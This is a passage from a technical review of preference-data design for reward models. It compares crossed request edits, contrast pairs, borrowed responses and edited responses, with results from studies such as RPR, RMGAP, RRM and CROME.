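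A high value is not always a mistake, because people in a hurry often want a shorter answer. The team should add items where the usual pattern fails, such as one where a user urgently needs the full list of documents for a visa appointment, but it should not try to remove every such association.

### Leaks that simple classifiers miss

Sakaguchi and colleagues found patterns that word counts did not reveal. In one pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can work out whether "them" means the balls or the blocks by matching the positive word with the thing he loves and the negative word with the thing he ignores. Many other pairs had the same structure with different words.

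Request edits could develop a similar pattern. In the Excel item, the new fact is a complication and the more cautious response wins. If most edits that reverse the preference work like this, a reward model can learn to choose the cautious response whenever the user mentions a complication. Someone should check a sample of finished items for such patterns. The editors can then write items in which a new fact favours the quicker response, such as that the user already has a backup.

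To detect patterns automatically, Sakaguchi and colleagues represented each sentence numerically and trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of the data. They removed up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers most often got right, and repeated the process until few such questions remained. This made the data less predictable but often removed one sentence and left its twin. About a third of the remaining questions had no twin according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, and slightly more than half according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). A filter like this must remove crossed items whole, because a leftover half is an ordinary comparison.

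Another check is to train a classifier to predict, from the edited requests alone, which ones reverse the winner. If it gets 70% right, editors are writing reversals and controls differently. A reward model could combine that difference with a visible feature of the original winners, such as greater length, to predict which response wins.

Data can pass all these checks and still have leaks. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), researchers hid one code word in the premise of each SNLI pair and another in the hypothesis. Only the two words together identified the label, so a model that saw both sentences could get every label right, but a model that saw one couldn't use the code. Finding a leak also doesn't prove that a trained model uses it, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, so the team still needs a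 request swap.

### Edits that change more than style

If editors choose their own edits, they will probably keep asking for simpler, shorter or more formal answers, which would repeat the narrow-edit problem from the SNLI studies. The table gives invented examples of edits that change the content a user needs.

| What changes | Edit | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | A film to watch with "my flatmate" becomes one to watch with "my six-year-old" | A courtroom thriller | An animated adventure |
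| Purpose | A photo of a painting "for a birthday card" becomes one "for my insurer" | Advice on even light and cropping | Advice to show the signature, the back and any damage |
| Constraint | For a trip from Leeds to a morning meeting in London, "my employer is paying" becomes "I can spend £20" | An early train | An overnight coach |
| Fact | A drooping tomato plant's soil is "wet" instead of "dry" | Water it | Let the soil dry out |
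| Earlier turn | "I haven't tried anything yet" becomes "I've already restarted the router" | Restart the router | Change the wifi channel |

In both versions of the last row, the user ends with the same message, saying that the wifi is slow and asking what to try next. The winner depends only on the earlier part of the conversation. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can neglect this part.

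Existing lists of contexts can help a team plan for variety. *PairPref* has eight categories, including the user's companions, time limits, resources and physical state. In one example, someone who loves very spicy food asks what to order, and the right choice changes when the person sharing the bowl has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The categories vary in size, with 296 pairs in which the recommendation is for someone else and only 54 that change the user's role.

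The software could assign a type of edit at random and let the editor decline if no natural edit of that type exists. Nobody seems to have tested this for preferences, but Sakaguchi and colleagues did something similar with topics by requiring workers to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. In pilot tests, this greatly increased the variety of their writing. The instructions should also show several kinds of edit, so that editors don't all copy one example. Gardner and colleagues recommend reducing the influence of instructions on what people write, and perhaps using different procedures for training and test data.

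### When annotators disagree

One objection is that many edits will leave annotators divided. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several judgements per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then looked for the causes in samples of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each.

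| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A more specific request can settle some of these disagreements, but context that wasn't chosen to separate the two responses may help only a little. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of responses with and without added context, which a language model had written as follow-up questions and answers about the user and the request. For responses that models had written without this context, average agreement with the majority rose from 71% to 75%, 66% to 71% and 71% to 74% for three pairs of models, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

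All six figures are also low, since three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if "tie" were a third option. Still, annotators given context gave somewhat fewer reasons based on surface features such as style and length, which suggests that the context affected what they looked for.

Context can also increase the number of ties. In the same experiment, adding context raised the share of comparisons that people judged a tie from 4% to 18% for one pair of models and from 7% to 13% for another, but lowered it from 11% to 9% for the third. When language models were the judges, context reduced ties from between 6% and 8% to less than 1%. A team that uses a model to settle its ties would therefore turn many of them into confident labels.

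Annotators need the options "about the same", "neither is acceptable" and "I can't tell from the request". The team also needs to decide how many votes to require. The next table assumes that annotators judge independently and that all three requests in an item must pass.

| Votes required for the intended winner | Items that pass if annotators guess | Items that pass if each annotator is right 85% of the time |
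|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 12.5% | 83% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.2% | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 58% |

Requiring four votes out of five is a reasonable compromise between a simple majority of three, which lets through too many bad items, and unanimity, which discards most of the good ones. *BenchPreS* required all three of its annotators to agree, but they were judging one situation at a time.

When an item fails, the written reasons show what to do with it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which researchers should fix, from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience, which they should record. For crossed items, this leads to the following rules:

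- If two or more people say "about the same" under the reversing edit, the edit is too weak. The editor gets one more attempt, and new annotators judge the result.
- If people misread the request or the instructions, the team corrects the wording and collects new judgements.
- If people assumed different things about the user, the editor adds the missing fact to the request.
- If people understood the request in the same way and still differ, the item leaves the crossed set. The team keeps the individual votes instead of choosing a winner.
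- If one request fails and nobody can repair it, the whole item leaves. The half that passed can join the ordinary comparisons.

Keeping the individual votes doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn from the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models, even when trained on every vote, favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

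Teams should not improve agreement by deleting dissenting votes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the three most similar judgements for each comparison and dropped comparisons whose judgements were still widely spread. Its agreement statistic rose to 0.843 out of 1, but removing dissenters raises such a statistic almost by definition. In a crossed item, the dissenter may be the only person who noticed that the request has two readings.

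Test items need a stricter standard than training items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable, so the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where someone had called a response "much better". The results therefore apply only to clear preferences, although a reward model also has to judge close calls.

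### When the edited request sounds wrong

Editors under pressure to reverse a preference may write things that no user would say. In the Excel item, someone could add "My manager has banned the Data tab." B would win, but the sentence exists only to rule out A. A reward model trained on many such requests might learn to handle artificial obstacles but improve little on real ones.

Experience with edited images suggests that teams should check that edits look natural. In *VisMin* (2024), a test based on very small changes to pictures, only 26% of the machine-made images passed the first human check, mainly because many looked unnatural. Text is easier to edit well. Malaviya and colleagues asked people to review their machine-written details, and the reviewers judged about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

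Asking annotators whether a request seems natural may not catch the unnatural ones. In the *PairPref* check, the two annotators rejected three and six of the 400 situations as unnatural or unanswerable, with no overlap. A better check is to mix edited requests with unedited ones from real users and ask annotators to identify the edited ones. If they do no better than chance, the edits are probably natural enough. If they often succeed, their explanations will show the editors what to avoid.

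Response exchange is another way to get natural requests. A team can search its logs for two real requests that differ in one important fact, generate an answer to each, and send all four request-answer pairings to step 5. This avoids editing, but each answer may repeat the distinguishing fact from its own request, so the keyword check matters more. Answers that open by restating the question are the most likely to do this, and the team can exclude them before anyone judges the pair.

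## What happens when the responses stay fixed and the request changes?

An early test of reward models, called Contrast Instructions, used a version of response exchange. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) took two similar requests with different good answers and offered both answers under each request. In one item, the requests are questions about what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. "Random Access Memory" should win for the RAM question and "Read-Only Memory" for the ROM question.

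The items came from four existing datasets, covering questions on StackExchange, machine translation, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. A language model called SimCSE turned every request into a vector, and the researchers kept pairs of requests with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The upper limit was meant to exclude pairs that mean the same thing, and the lower limit excluded pairs with little in common. This method takes almost no work because nobody writes new text, but it doesn't guarantee that each response wins only under its own request. Three of the researchers judged 100 random items, and their majority vote matched the intended winner 82.8% of the time.

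They then tested reward models built on LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters. One had trained on ordinary comparisons from these datasets, and another had also trained on contrast pairs made from the training data.

| Test | Ordinary training | With contrast pairs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 75.6% | 76.6% | |
| Two responses, one request | 53.6% | 64.2% | 82.8% |
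| One response, two requests | 49.4% | 62.9% | 81.7% |

The last row measures whether a response scores higher under its own request than under the other one. A good reward model can fail this test because its scores aren't comparable between requests, so the middle row is the fair test. A response-only scorer would average 50% on it, and models with ordinary training scored only 3.6 points above that.

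Accuracy was lowest on news summaries, at 47.7%. In one item, one article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm and the other is about a couple who had trouble conceiving. The summaries name these people, so matching the names would be enough to answer correctly. In ordinary training data, both summaries are of the same article, so the model gains little by checking the subject. But people got only 78% of the summary items right, which is low for such an easy task, so some items may have been faulty.

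These figures probably don't describe current reward models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, newer models usually scored a response highest when it was paired with its own request, although the other requests were random rather than similar.

Adding contrast pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the fair test by 10.6 points. Part of that gain could come from having more data, because no model was trained on the same number of extra ordinary comparisons. Even with the pairs, the models still scored almost 19 points below people on a test built in the same way as those pairs.

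### Did the chatbots improve?

Shen and colleagues also trained two chatbots on StackExchange questions, one using the ordinary reward model and the other using the reward model trained on contrast pairs. Training on these pairs had raised the reward model's accuracy from 50.1% to 60.9% on StackExchange contrast items, but only from 67.3% to 67.9% on ordinary StackExchange comparisons.

Human raters preferred the second chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the first chatbot's 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The average usefulness rating, on a scale from 0% to 100%, rose from 50.9% to 57.8%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for conversations.

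Because ordinary accuracy had barely changed, the contrast pairs are a plausible cause of the improvement. However, raters gave both chatbots about the same relevance score, 92%. The first chatbot already stayed on topic, which left little room for improvement even though the pairs teach a model to match answers to questions. The comparison also covers only two chatbots, both built on a model that is weak by current standards, and repeated training runs can differ.

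### Two good responses and two contexts

In Contrast Instructions, the losing response is often wrong or off topic. "Read-Only Memory" is simply a false answer to the question about RAM. Pitis and colleagues wanted both responses to be good, so that only the context would decide between them. They call their data Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), and GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost all of it:

1. The researchers took about 42,000 requests from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, leaving out those with an explicitly correct answer.
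2. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and a good response to suit each. It chose from six kinds of criteria, drawn from a list of 40 that included scientific rigour, humour and economic feasibility. The two criteria could not be opposites, and neither could be as simple as "level of detail".
3. GPT-4 Turbo reviewed the items, with instructions to expect most of them to fail. About 32,000 passed.
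4. It wrote a scenario to go with each criterion, describing a user whose situation implied the criterion without stating it, and then reviewed the scenarios too.
5. If one half of an item failed, the researchers dropped the whole item.

This left 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing, with no requests in common. Each item has one version with criteria as the context and another with scenarios. The researchers judged 100 comparisons from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of them for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for scenarios runs from about 91% to 99%. They had aimed for clear labels, and acknowledge that this made the comparisons rather easy for anyone who has the context.

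Without the context, models agreed with the labels about half the time. With it, the eight models that had not trained on RPR agreed with 68% to 93% of the labels when the context was a criterion, and 63% to 81% when it was a scenario. Scenarios are harder because the model has to work out what the user wants.

Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral RM, a reward model with seven billion parameters. They used 10,167 comparisons with criteria, 10,167 with scenarios and 13,333 ordinary ones from UltraFeedback. The ordinary comparisons came with a general context such as "Overall quality".

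| Test | Context given? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | Yes | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| RPR scenarios | Yes | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | Yes | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | Yes | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench | Yes | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench | No | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| HHH | No | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | No | 77.6% | 77.2% |

The first two rows show the largest gains, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote those test items using the same instructions it used for the training items. The model may partly have learned how GPT-4 Turbo adapts a response to a criterion.

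Multifaceted Bench is better evidence of transfer. It comes from a separate dataset in which the same user request appears with several system prompts (standing instructions that here describe what the user values). Pitis and colleagues made 918 comparisons by pairing responses written for different system prompts. Without the system prompts, Mistral RM got 51.6% right, which is close to chance, so the better response depends on the context here too. The gain of 10.8 points therefore suggests that the model had learned something general about using context. Language models wrote this dataset as well, so it doesn't show how the model would do with contexts that people write.

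Without added context, accuracy on existing benchmarks hardly changed. It rose by 2 points on RewardBench, a collection of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, and fell by 0.4 points on each of the other two benchmarks. The model had become much more responsive to context without losing its default preferences. The ordinary comparisons in the training mixture may have helped preserve those preferences.

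On Chatbot Arena, which records users' choices between two chatbots, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 90.9% when GPT-4 Turbo supplied a criterion for each comparison, but GPT-4 Turbo had seen which response the user preferred before writing the criterion. When it wrote the criterion without seeing the user's choice, the fine-tuned model scored 78.1%, slightly below the original model's 79.3%. The fine-tuned model was better at following a correct criterion, but this did not help when GPT-4 Turbo had to guess the criterion.

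The results were similar for a smaller, two-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma. Its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 90.9% on RPR scenarios and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench. After fine-tuning, it did as well on Multifaceted Bench as the larger model had before its own fine-tuning.

### Did the reversals cause the gains?

Fine-tuning on any data with explicit criteria might teach a model to read those criteria, even if they never change the winner. Pitis and colleagues tested this using the Preference Collection, the training data that accompany Preference Bench. The first section showed that the criteria in Preference Bench hardly affect which response wins. They also tried a mixture of the Preference Collection, ordinary comparisons and the Multifaceted Collection, the training data that accompany Multifaceted Bench. An asterisk marks a test from the same source as some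 of the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | RewardBench with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Preference Collection | 79.8% | 64.1% | 87.0% |
| Mixture with Multifaceted Collection | 86.1% | 84.7%* | 86.2% |
| RPR and ordinary comparisons | 96.2%* | 78.7% | 87.1% |

Training on the Preference Collection improved RewardBench results as much as training on RPR did, so that gain doesn't need reversals. It may come from practice with criteria or simply from more training. On Multifaceted Bench, where the context decides the winner, training on the Preference Collection made the model worse, while training on RPR made it much better.

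Learning also transferred in the other direction. The mixture that included the Multifaceted Collection raised accuracy on RPR scenarios by 11.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the Preference Collection alone. Different researchers built RPR and the Multifaceted Collection using different instructions, so a shared writing habit is less likely to explain these gains than those on RPR's own test. The training sets differed in size and in their share of ordinary comparisons, so the reversals may not account for the whole difference.

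### Training on half of each item

For every item, Pitis and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen half of the criteria version and one randomly chosen half of the scenario version, rather than on complete crossed items. If they made the two choices independently, both halves would have the same winner in about half of the items. A response-only scorer that memorised the training data could get both comparisons right in those items and one of two right in the others, for 75% overall, compared with at most 50% on complete items.

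Random halves still prevent the scorer from learning a shortcut that works on new items. Chance decides which half goes into the data, so longer responses win about as often as shorter ones, and the same is true of any other feature of the responses. The remaining risk is memorisation, which this experiment limited by making only a single pass through the data. Nobody seems to have compared random halves with complete items. If random halves work as well, a team could cover twice as many pairs of responses with the same number of training comparisons, though it would still have to write both requests for each pair.

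The test also seems to have used only one half of each item, so the consistency score is not available for RPR. On complete items, a reward model that doesn't see the context must get exactly half of the comparisons right, apart from ties, but one such model got 52.3%.

### One context for many requests

A context can also describe the user rather than the task. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test items five times, each time playing a different invented user. One user wants precise facts without embellishment, and another likes stories and metaphors.

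Without a profile of the user, the fine-tuned model agreed with the labels 52.8% of the time on average. For the two users who liked narrative and creative writing, agreement was only 31% and 37%, so the model's default preferences were worse than guessing. With the profiles, average agreement rose to 80.3%, compared with 70.7% for the original Mistral RM. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred each profile from 32 of the user's choices, average agreement was 76.2%, so someone who has used a chatbot for a while may not need to state a context for every request. But the users and their choices were simulated, and real people are probably less predictable.

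### When the context asks for a bad response

A reward model that follows the context should change its ratings sharply when the context is extreme. Pitis and colleagues added one of two unusual criteria to existing comparisons. With the reversed criterion, the request is for bad examples and poor responses should get higher ratings, so agreement with the original labels should fall well below 50%. With the nonsense criterion, the response should make no sense and the rating should be random, so agreement should be about 50%. The table shows agreement with the original labels on Chatbot Arena.

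| Model | No added criterion | Reversed criterion | Nonsense criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| Mistral RM fine-tuned on RPR | 77.2% | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 35.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 49.8% |

If a model completely reversed its usual preferences, its score would fall from 77% to 23%. The original Mistral RM's score fell about a quarter of that distance, and the fine-tuned version's fell about half. On Preference Bench, the reversed criterion brought the original to 50.5% and the fine-tuned version to 29.3%. RPR's criteria were all meant to be reasonable, so requests with unreasonable criteria were new to the model. Training on reasonable reversals helped with unreasonable ones, but much of the default preference remained.

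The nonsense results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo rates each response separately, and the researchers broke its ties at random, so giving both responses the same low rating would also produce agreement near 50%. A model could reasonably prefer whichever response makes less sense, which would put its agreement below 50%. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 28.9% on Preference Bench under this criterion.

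### Four responses and newer reward models

The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In May 2026, Zhou and Li published RMGAP, which tests newer models. It has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four responses with the same content in different styles, and four requests, each meant to make a different response the best choice.

Seven language models wrote the responses in assigned styles. A style has five dimensions (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels. Any two responses in an item differ by at least eight levels in total. For example, going from casual to highly formal and from terse to verbose makes eight. A language model then used all four responses to write the requests, with instructions to describe a situation without naming the style. Two other models checked the results, and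 a third settled their disagreements.

As the first section noted, a response-only scorer gets 25% right when it picks among all four responses and 50% right on pairs. Each of the six possible pairs appears twice in the test, once under each response's own request. The scorer chooses the same response both times, so it is right once per pair, or on 6 of the 12 comparisons.

Random guessing gives the same two percentages as a response-only scorer, but a third measure, ranking consistency, distinguishes them. Each request has two paraphrases, and ranking consistency is how often a model ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings. A response-only scorer always gives the same order. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so a model that ranks at random gives the same order all three times in only 1 of 576 cases, or about 0.2%.

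| Scorer | Pairwise | Best of four | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only scorer | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |

The Skywork model had the best pairwise accuracy of the 24 models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model used as a judge, was the best at choosing among four responses. Both clearly use the request, but a developer who used either to pick the best of four would get the intended response less than half the time. The judge's rankings also changed with the wording of the request far more often than the Skywork model's did.

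Two models trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, had only 54% and 55% accuracy on pairs when used as scorers. Yet their rankings were the same under all three wordings more than half the time. One would expect low accuracy and stable rankings from models that judge mostly by the responses.

RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on best of four, about what a response-only scorer would get, but an error in loading or running the model is a more likely explanation. Its ranking consistency was 0.6%, so its rankings were close to random. It also appears to be the model that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned, which got 86.7% on RPR criteria before fine-tuning.

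Some judges fell below the baselines. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 30% of the pairs right when it rated each response from 1 to 10. Whole-number ratings often tie, and RMGAP counts ties as errors, so the low score doesn't mean that the judge usually preferred the wrong response.

Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the items by hand but report no human accuracy score, so it is unclear how far below human performance 70% is. Some items look debatable. In their example about armed robbery, one request asks for a basic explanation for someone who has never heard of it. Two of the four responses explain it in everyday language, and a person might reasonably choose either.

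Other requests may be too easy. The same request contains the phrase "no legal jargon", and another in that item includes "precise, objective definition", despite the instruction not to name the style. A scorer could match such phrases to the responses without understanding the user's situation.

RMGAP also varies only style, so it doesn't test whether a new fact, a budget or an earlier message changes which response is better. For mathematics and code, Zhou and Li kept only responses with correct answers or working programs. The best reward model's pairwise accuracy was 65.9% on these tasks, compared with 73.1% on chat. They suggest that a derivation or a program leaves less room for differences in style.

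### When two sentences reverse the labels

RMGAP tests existing models and doesn't show how to train better ones. RPR and Contrast Instructions suggest that training with changed requests does little harm to ordinary accuracy, but Mao and colleagues found a case where it harmed accuracy.

One experiment used SHP, a dataset in which Reddit votes decide which of two replies wins. Half of the comparisons were also copied, with the label reversed and one sentence added to the request. If the longer reply had won in the original, the added sentence was "Give a response that is as short as possible." Otherwise, it asked for a response as long as possible. The original and its copy form a crossed item.

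The reward models were trained from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and tested on RewardBench. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons only | 84.9% | 31.3% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| With flipped copies | 80.7% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 46.4% |
| With flipped copies, prioritised | 84.3% | 30.9% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 51.6% |

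The flipped copies lowered the average by 5.6 points, and more than half of that drop came from reasoning. Guessing would score 50%, so even the model trained on the original comparisons was useful only on ordinary chat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what flipped copies would do to a competent reward model.

Mao and colleagues attribute the fall to response length, which is easy to learn and is enough on its own to predict the flipped labels. They report that the prompt-free part of the reward came to dominate the scores and strongly favoured the replies that had originally lost.

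When each comparison is repeated with the same two replies and a request changed so that the other reply wins, length alone can't predict the winner across the combined data. If the longer reply wins 60 of 100 original comparisons, it wins 40 of the 100 changed copies. A scorer that always picks the longer reply therefore gets 100 of the 200 right, and so does one that always picks the shorter reply.

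A model that also reads the added sentence can still use length to predict the flipped labels. It could choose the longer or shorter reply as the sentence asks, and the longer one when there is no such sentence. It would get all 100 copies and 60 of the originals right, or 80% overall, while ignoring the rest of every request. The keyword check in the previous section would find this kind of leak.

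A model that uses the sentence could also produce the finding about the prompt-free part. Suppose it gives the correct reply in an original comparison a lead of only 0.5. In the flipped copy, where the sentence makes the answer obvious, it gives the other reply a lead of 5. Both choices are correct. But if the two requests have equal weight, the prompt-free part is the average of 0.5 and −5, or −2.25, which favours the original loser. The average is negative only because the lead is larger in the easier comparison.

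This doesn't explain why accuracy on RewardBench fell, and Mao and colleagues may still be right that the model learned a response-only preference. Its reasoning accuracy was 36.5%, well below chance, so it consistently favoured the wrong answers. A small model may not fully separate requests with the extra sentence from those without it, and its preference for the original losers could then carry over to ordinary requests. Testing the model on held-out items from the original and flipped halves separately would help settle this. If it prefers the original loser in both halves, it is ignoring the added sentence, but if it gets both halves right, something else caused the drop.

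The flipped labels may be part of the problem. A rule assigned them, so nobody checked that the other reply was better under the new request. If someone asks how to remove a wine stain and wants the shortest possible answer, the rule marks a short joke as better than a slightly longer reply that works. The rule also applies when the lengths differ by a single word. Training on such copies teaches a model to ignore quality whenever the request mentions length. The protocol in the previous section would exclude many of these pairs because it requires both responses to be good.

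Prioritised training, which trains first on comparisons with a small prompt-free lead, brought the average back to 51.6%. Mao and colleagues say it did so by favouring the original comparisons over the flipped copies. The result was still no better than training without the copies, so it isn't evidence that the copies taught the model anything useful.

RPR and the flipped Reddit comparisons both reverse a preference by changing the request, but they differ in several other ways.

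| | RPR | Flipped Reddit comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Trained reward model, 7 billion parameters | Language model, 1 billion parameters |
| What changes in the request | Thousands of different criteria and scenarios | One of two fixed sentences |
| Response that loses after the reversal | A good answer to another need | The reply that voters had preferred |
| Change on RewardBench without added context | +2.0 points | −5.6 points |

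Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. The second difference is a strong candidate because of the narrow-edit problem from the SNLI studies: two sentences about length are about as narrow as edits can be. A team could test this by starting from the same small model and the same Reddit replies, keeping the pairs in which both replies are good, and comparing the two fixed sentences with varied requests that people have checked.

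## Do other changes to data or training do as well?

For each crossed item, someone has to write a second request and other people have to check it. Several groups have tried to weaken shortcuts with less work, by reusing responses from other requests, editing responses automatically or changing the training procedure. Most of these methods raise accuracy on standard benchmarks. It is less clear whether they help a reward model choose between two responses that both address the request, or only help it detect a response that doesn't.

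### Borrowing responses from other requests

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", starts from a diagram of causes and effects. The request and the two responses together determine how much better one response meets the user's need. The two responses alone determine how they differ in features such as length and formatting. Both quantities may directly affect the label, and the aim is a reward model that the feature differences do not directly affect.

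Ordinary comparisons can't always show whether the second arrow exists. Quality and length, for example, may favour the same response every time.

The remedy is to borrow responses. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each request has its own two responses and four from two other requests. Six responses make 15 pairs:

- One pair is the original comparison.
- Eight pairs set one of the request's own responses against a borrowed one, and the request's own response wins.
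- Six pairs contain two borrowed responses, and the label is a tie.

If the request is for a banana bread recipe, even the worse of two recipes beats a good answer about tenancy law, and two answers about tenancy law tie. These comparisons can be made without anyone writing or labeling anything.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons and a nine-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, that reads both responses at once and picks one. They first trained an ordinary version and ran it on a random half of the new comparisons, about 4.9 million. It was already within 0.2 of the target probability on roughly two-thirds of them, so they kept only the other 1.7 million or so. Training on these 1.7 million together with the original data raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%.

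Two groups have since retrained RRM as a baseline for their own methods. Mao and colleagues used 300,000 comparisons from the same collection and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 70,000 comparisons and the same Gemma model as the original RRM study. The table shows how many percentage points RRM gained or lost relative to ordinary training in each case.

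| RewardBench category | Original, 700,000 comparisons | Retrained on 300,000 | Retrained on 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.3 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Hard chat | +14.0 | +6 | +4.6 |
| Safety | +5.4 | +8 | −8.8 |
| Reasoning | −4.0 | +4 | +8.5 |
| Average | +3.5 | +5 | +1.3 |

The average rose each time, but only the gain on hard chat is large and consistent. Borrowed responses should help there, because many of the losing responses in that category answer a slightly different instruction.

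The labelling rule may explain the fall in safety, because it is sound only if the original loser is still an acceptable answer to its own request. Suppose someone asks for help with a burglary and one of the two original responses provides it. A polite refusal borrowed from another request would be the better reply, but the rule makes the burglary advice the winner. This can't be the whole explanation, since safety improved in the other two experiments. Lu and colleagues also had to handle ties differently, because their model scores each response separately. They penalised any difference between the scores of tied responses.

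### What a mismatch can teach

Before filtering, each response wins four mismatched comparisons under its own request and loses four when it is borrowed for another request. The model therefore can't predict the winner from the responses alone and has to use the request.

However, it may use the request only to check the subject. Suppose a scorer gives 0 to any response off the subject, and 10 points plus one for every 100 words to any response on the subject. This scorer gets all 14 new comparisons right, including the ties, but still chooses between two relevant responses by length. Given the plain and technical explanations of vaccines, it would prefer the longer one for both the seven-year-old and the immunology students.

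Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's swaps with random requests showed that many reward models can already check whether a response is on the same subject as the request. Mismatches are harder to detect when the response is borrowed from a similar request, which is how Contrast Instructions chose its pairs, but the borrowed response is then more likely to be a good answer too.

Mismatches can still weaken a shortcut indirectly. Filtering keeps comparisons that the ordinary model gets wrong, and if that model favours length, the borrowed response will often be the longer one in those comparisons. The winner was longer in around 60% of the original comparisons, while the final training set was much closer to balanced. A real model won't separate relevant from irrelevant responses as cleanly as the imaginary scorer does, so what it learns about length from mismatches can affect how it scores ordinary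 comparisons.

Liu and colleagues tested this by planting a shortcut. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of winning responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to a random share of new responses and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. That is good evidence against reliance on one arbitrary feature, but it doesn't show that RRM's scores depend more on the request.

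### Edited responses and irrelevant requests

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a method that adds two kinds of comparison to the training data. For the first, a language model lists features that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites a response to change one of them, making a good answer worse or a poor answer better. CROME labels the better version the winner. For the second, it places both the original and the edited pairs under unrelated requests and labels them as ties. As in RRM, a filter keeps the new comparisons that are difficult for an ordinary reward model.

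The CROME abstract reports an improvement of up to 5.4% in average RewardBench accuracy, though one passage in the introduction says 4.5%. The largest gains were 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. CROME's developers don't have to know which shortcuts the data contain, an advantage over methods that correct only for length.

As explained earlier, editing responses can't make the request necessary. The ties do create some pressure to use the request. Suppose response A beats response B under their own request, and the same pair appears once more under an irrelevant request, where training aims for a 50% chance. A response-only scorer has the same gap d in both cases, and its average loss is

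average loss = ln(1 + e^(−d)) + d/4

The loss is lowest at d = 1.10, where it is 0.562 and the scorer gives A a 75% chance under both requests. A model that uses the request can lower the loss to nearly 0.347. The tie makes the response-only scorer less confident, but it still ranks A first, which is correct in the only comparison that has a winner. For a crossed item, where the winner reverses, the last term is d/2 instead of d/4, the loss is lowest at d = 0, and the scorer can't get both comparisons right.

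The tie label is also debatable. If one of two irrelevant responses insults the user, most people would still prefer the other one. Labeling them a tie could train a model to ignore a defect that matters whatever the request.

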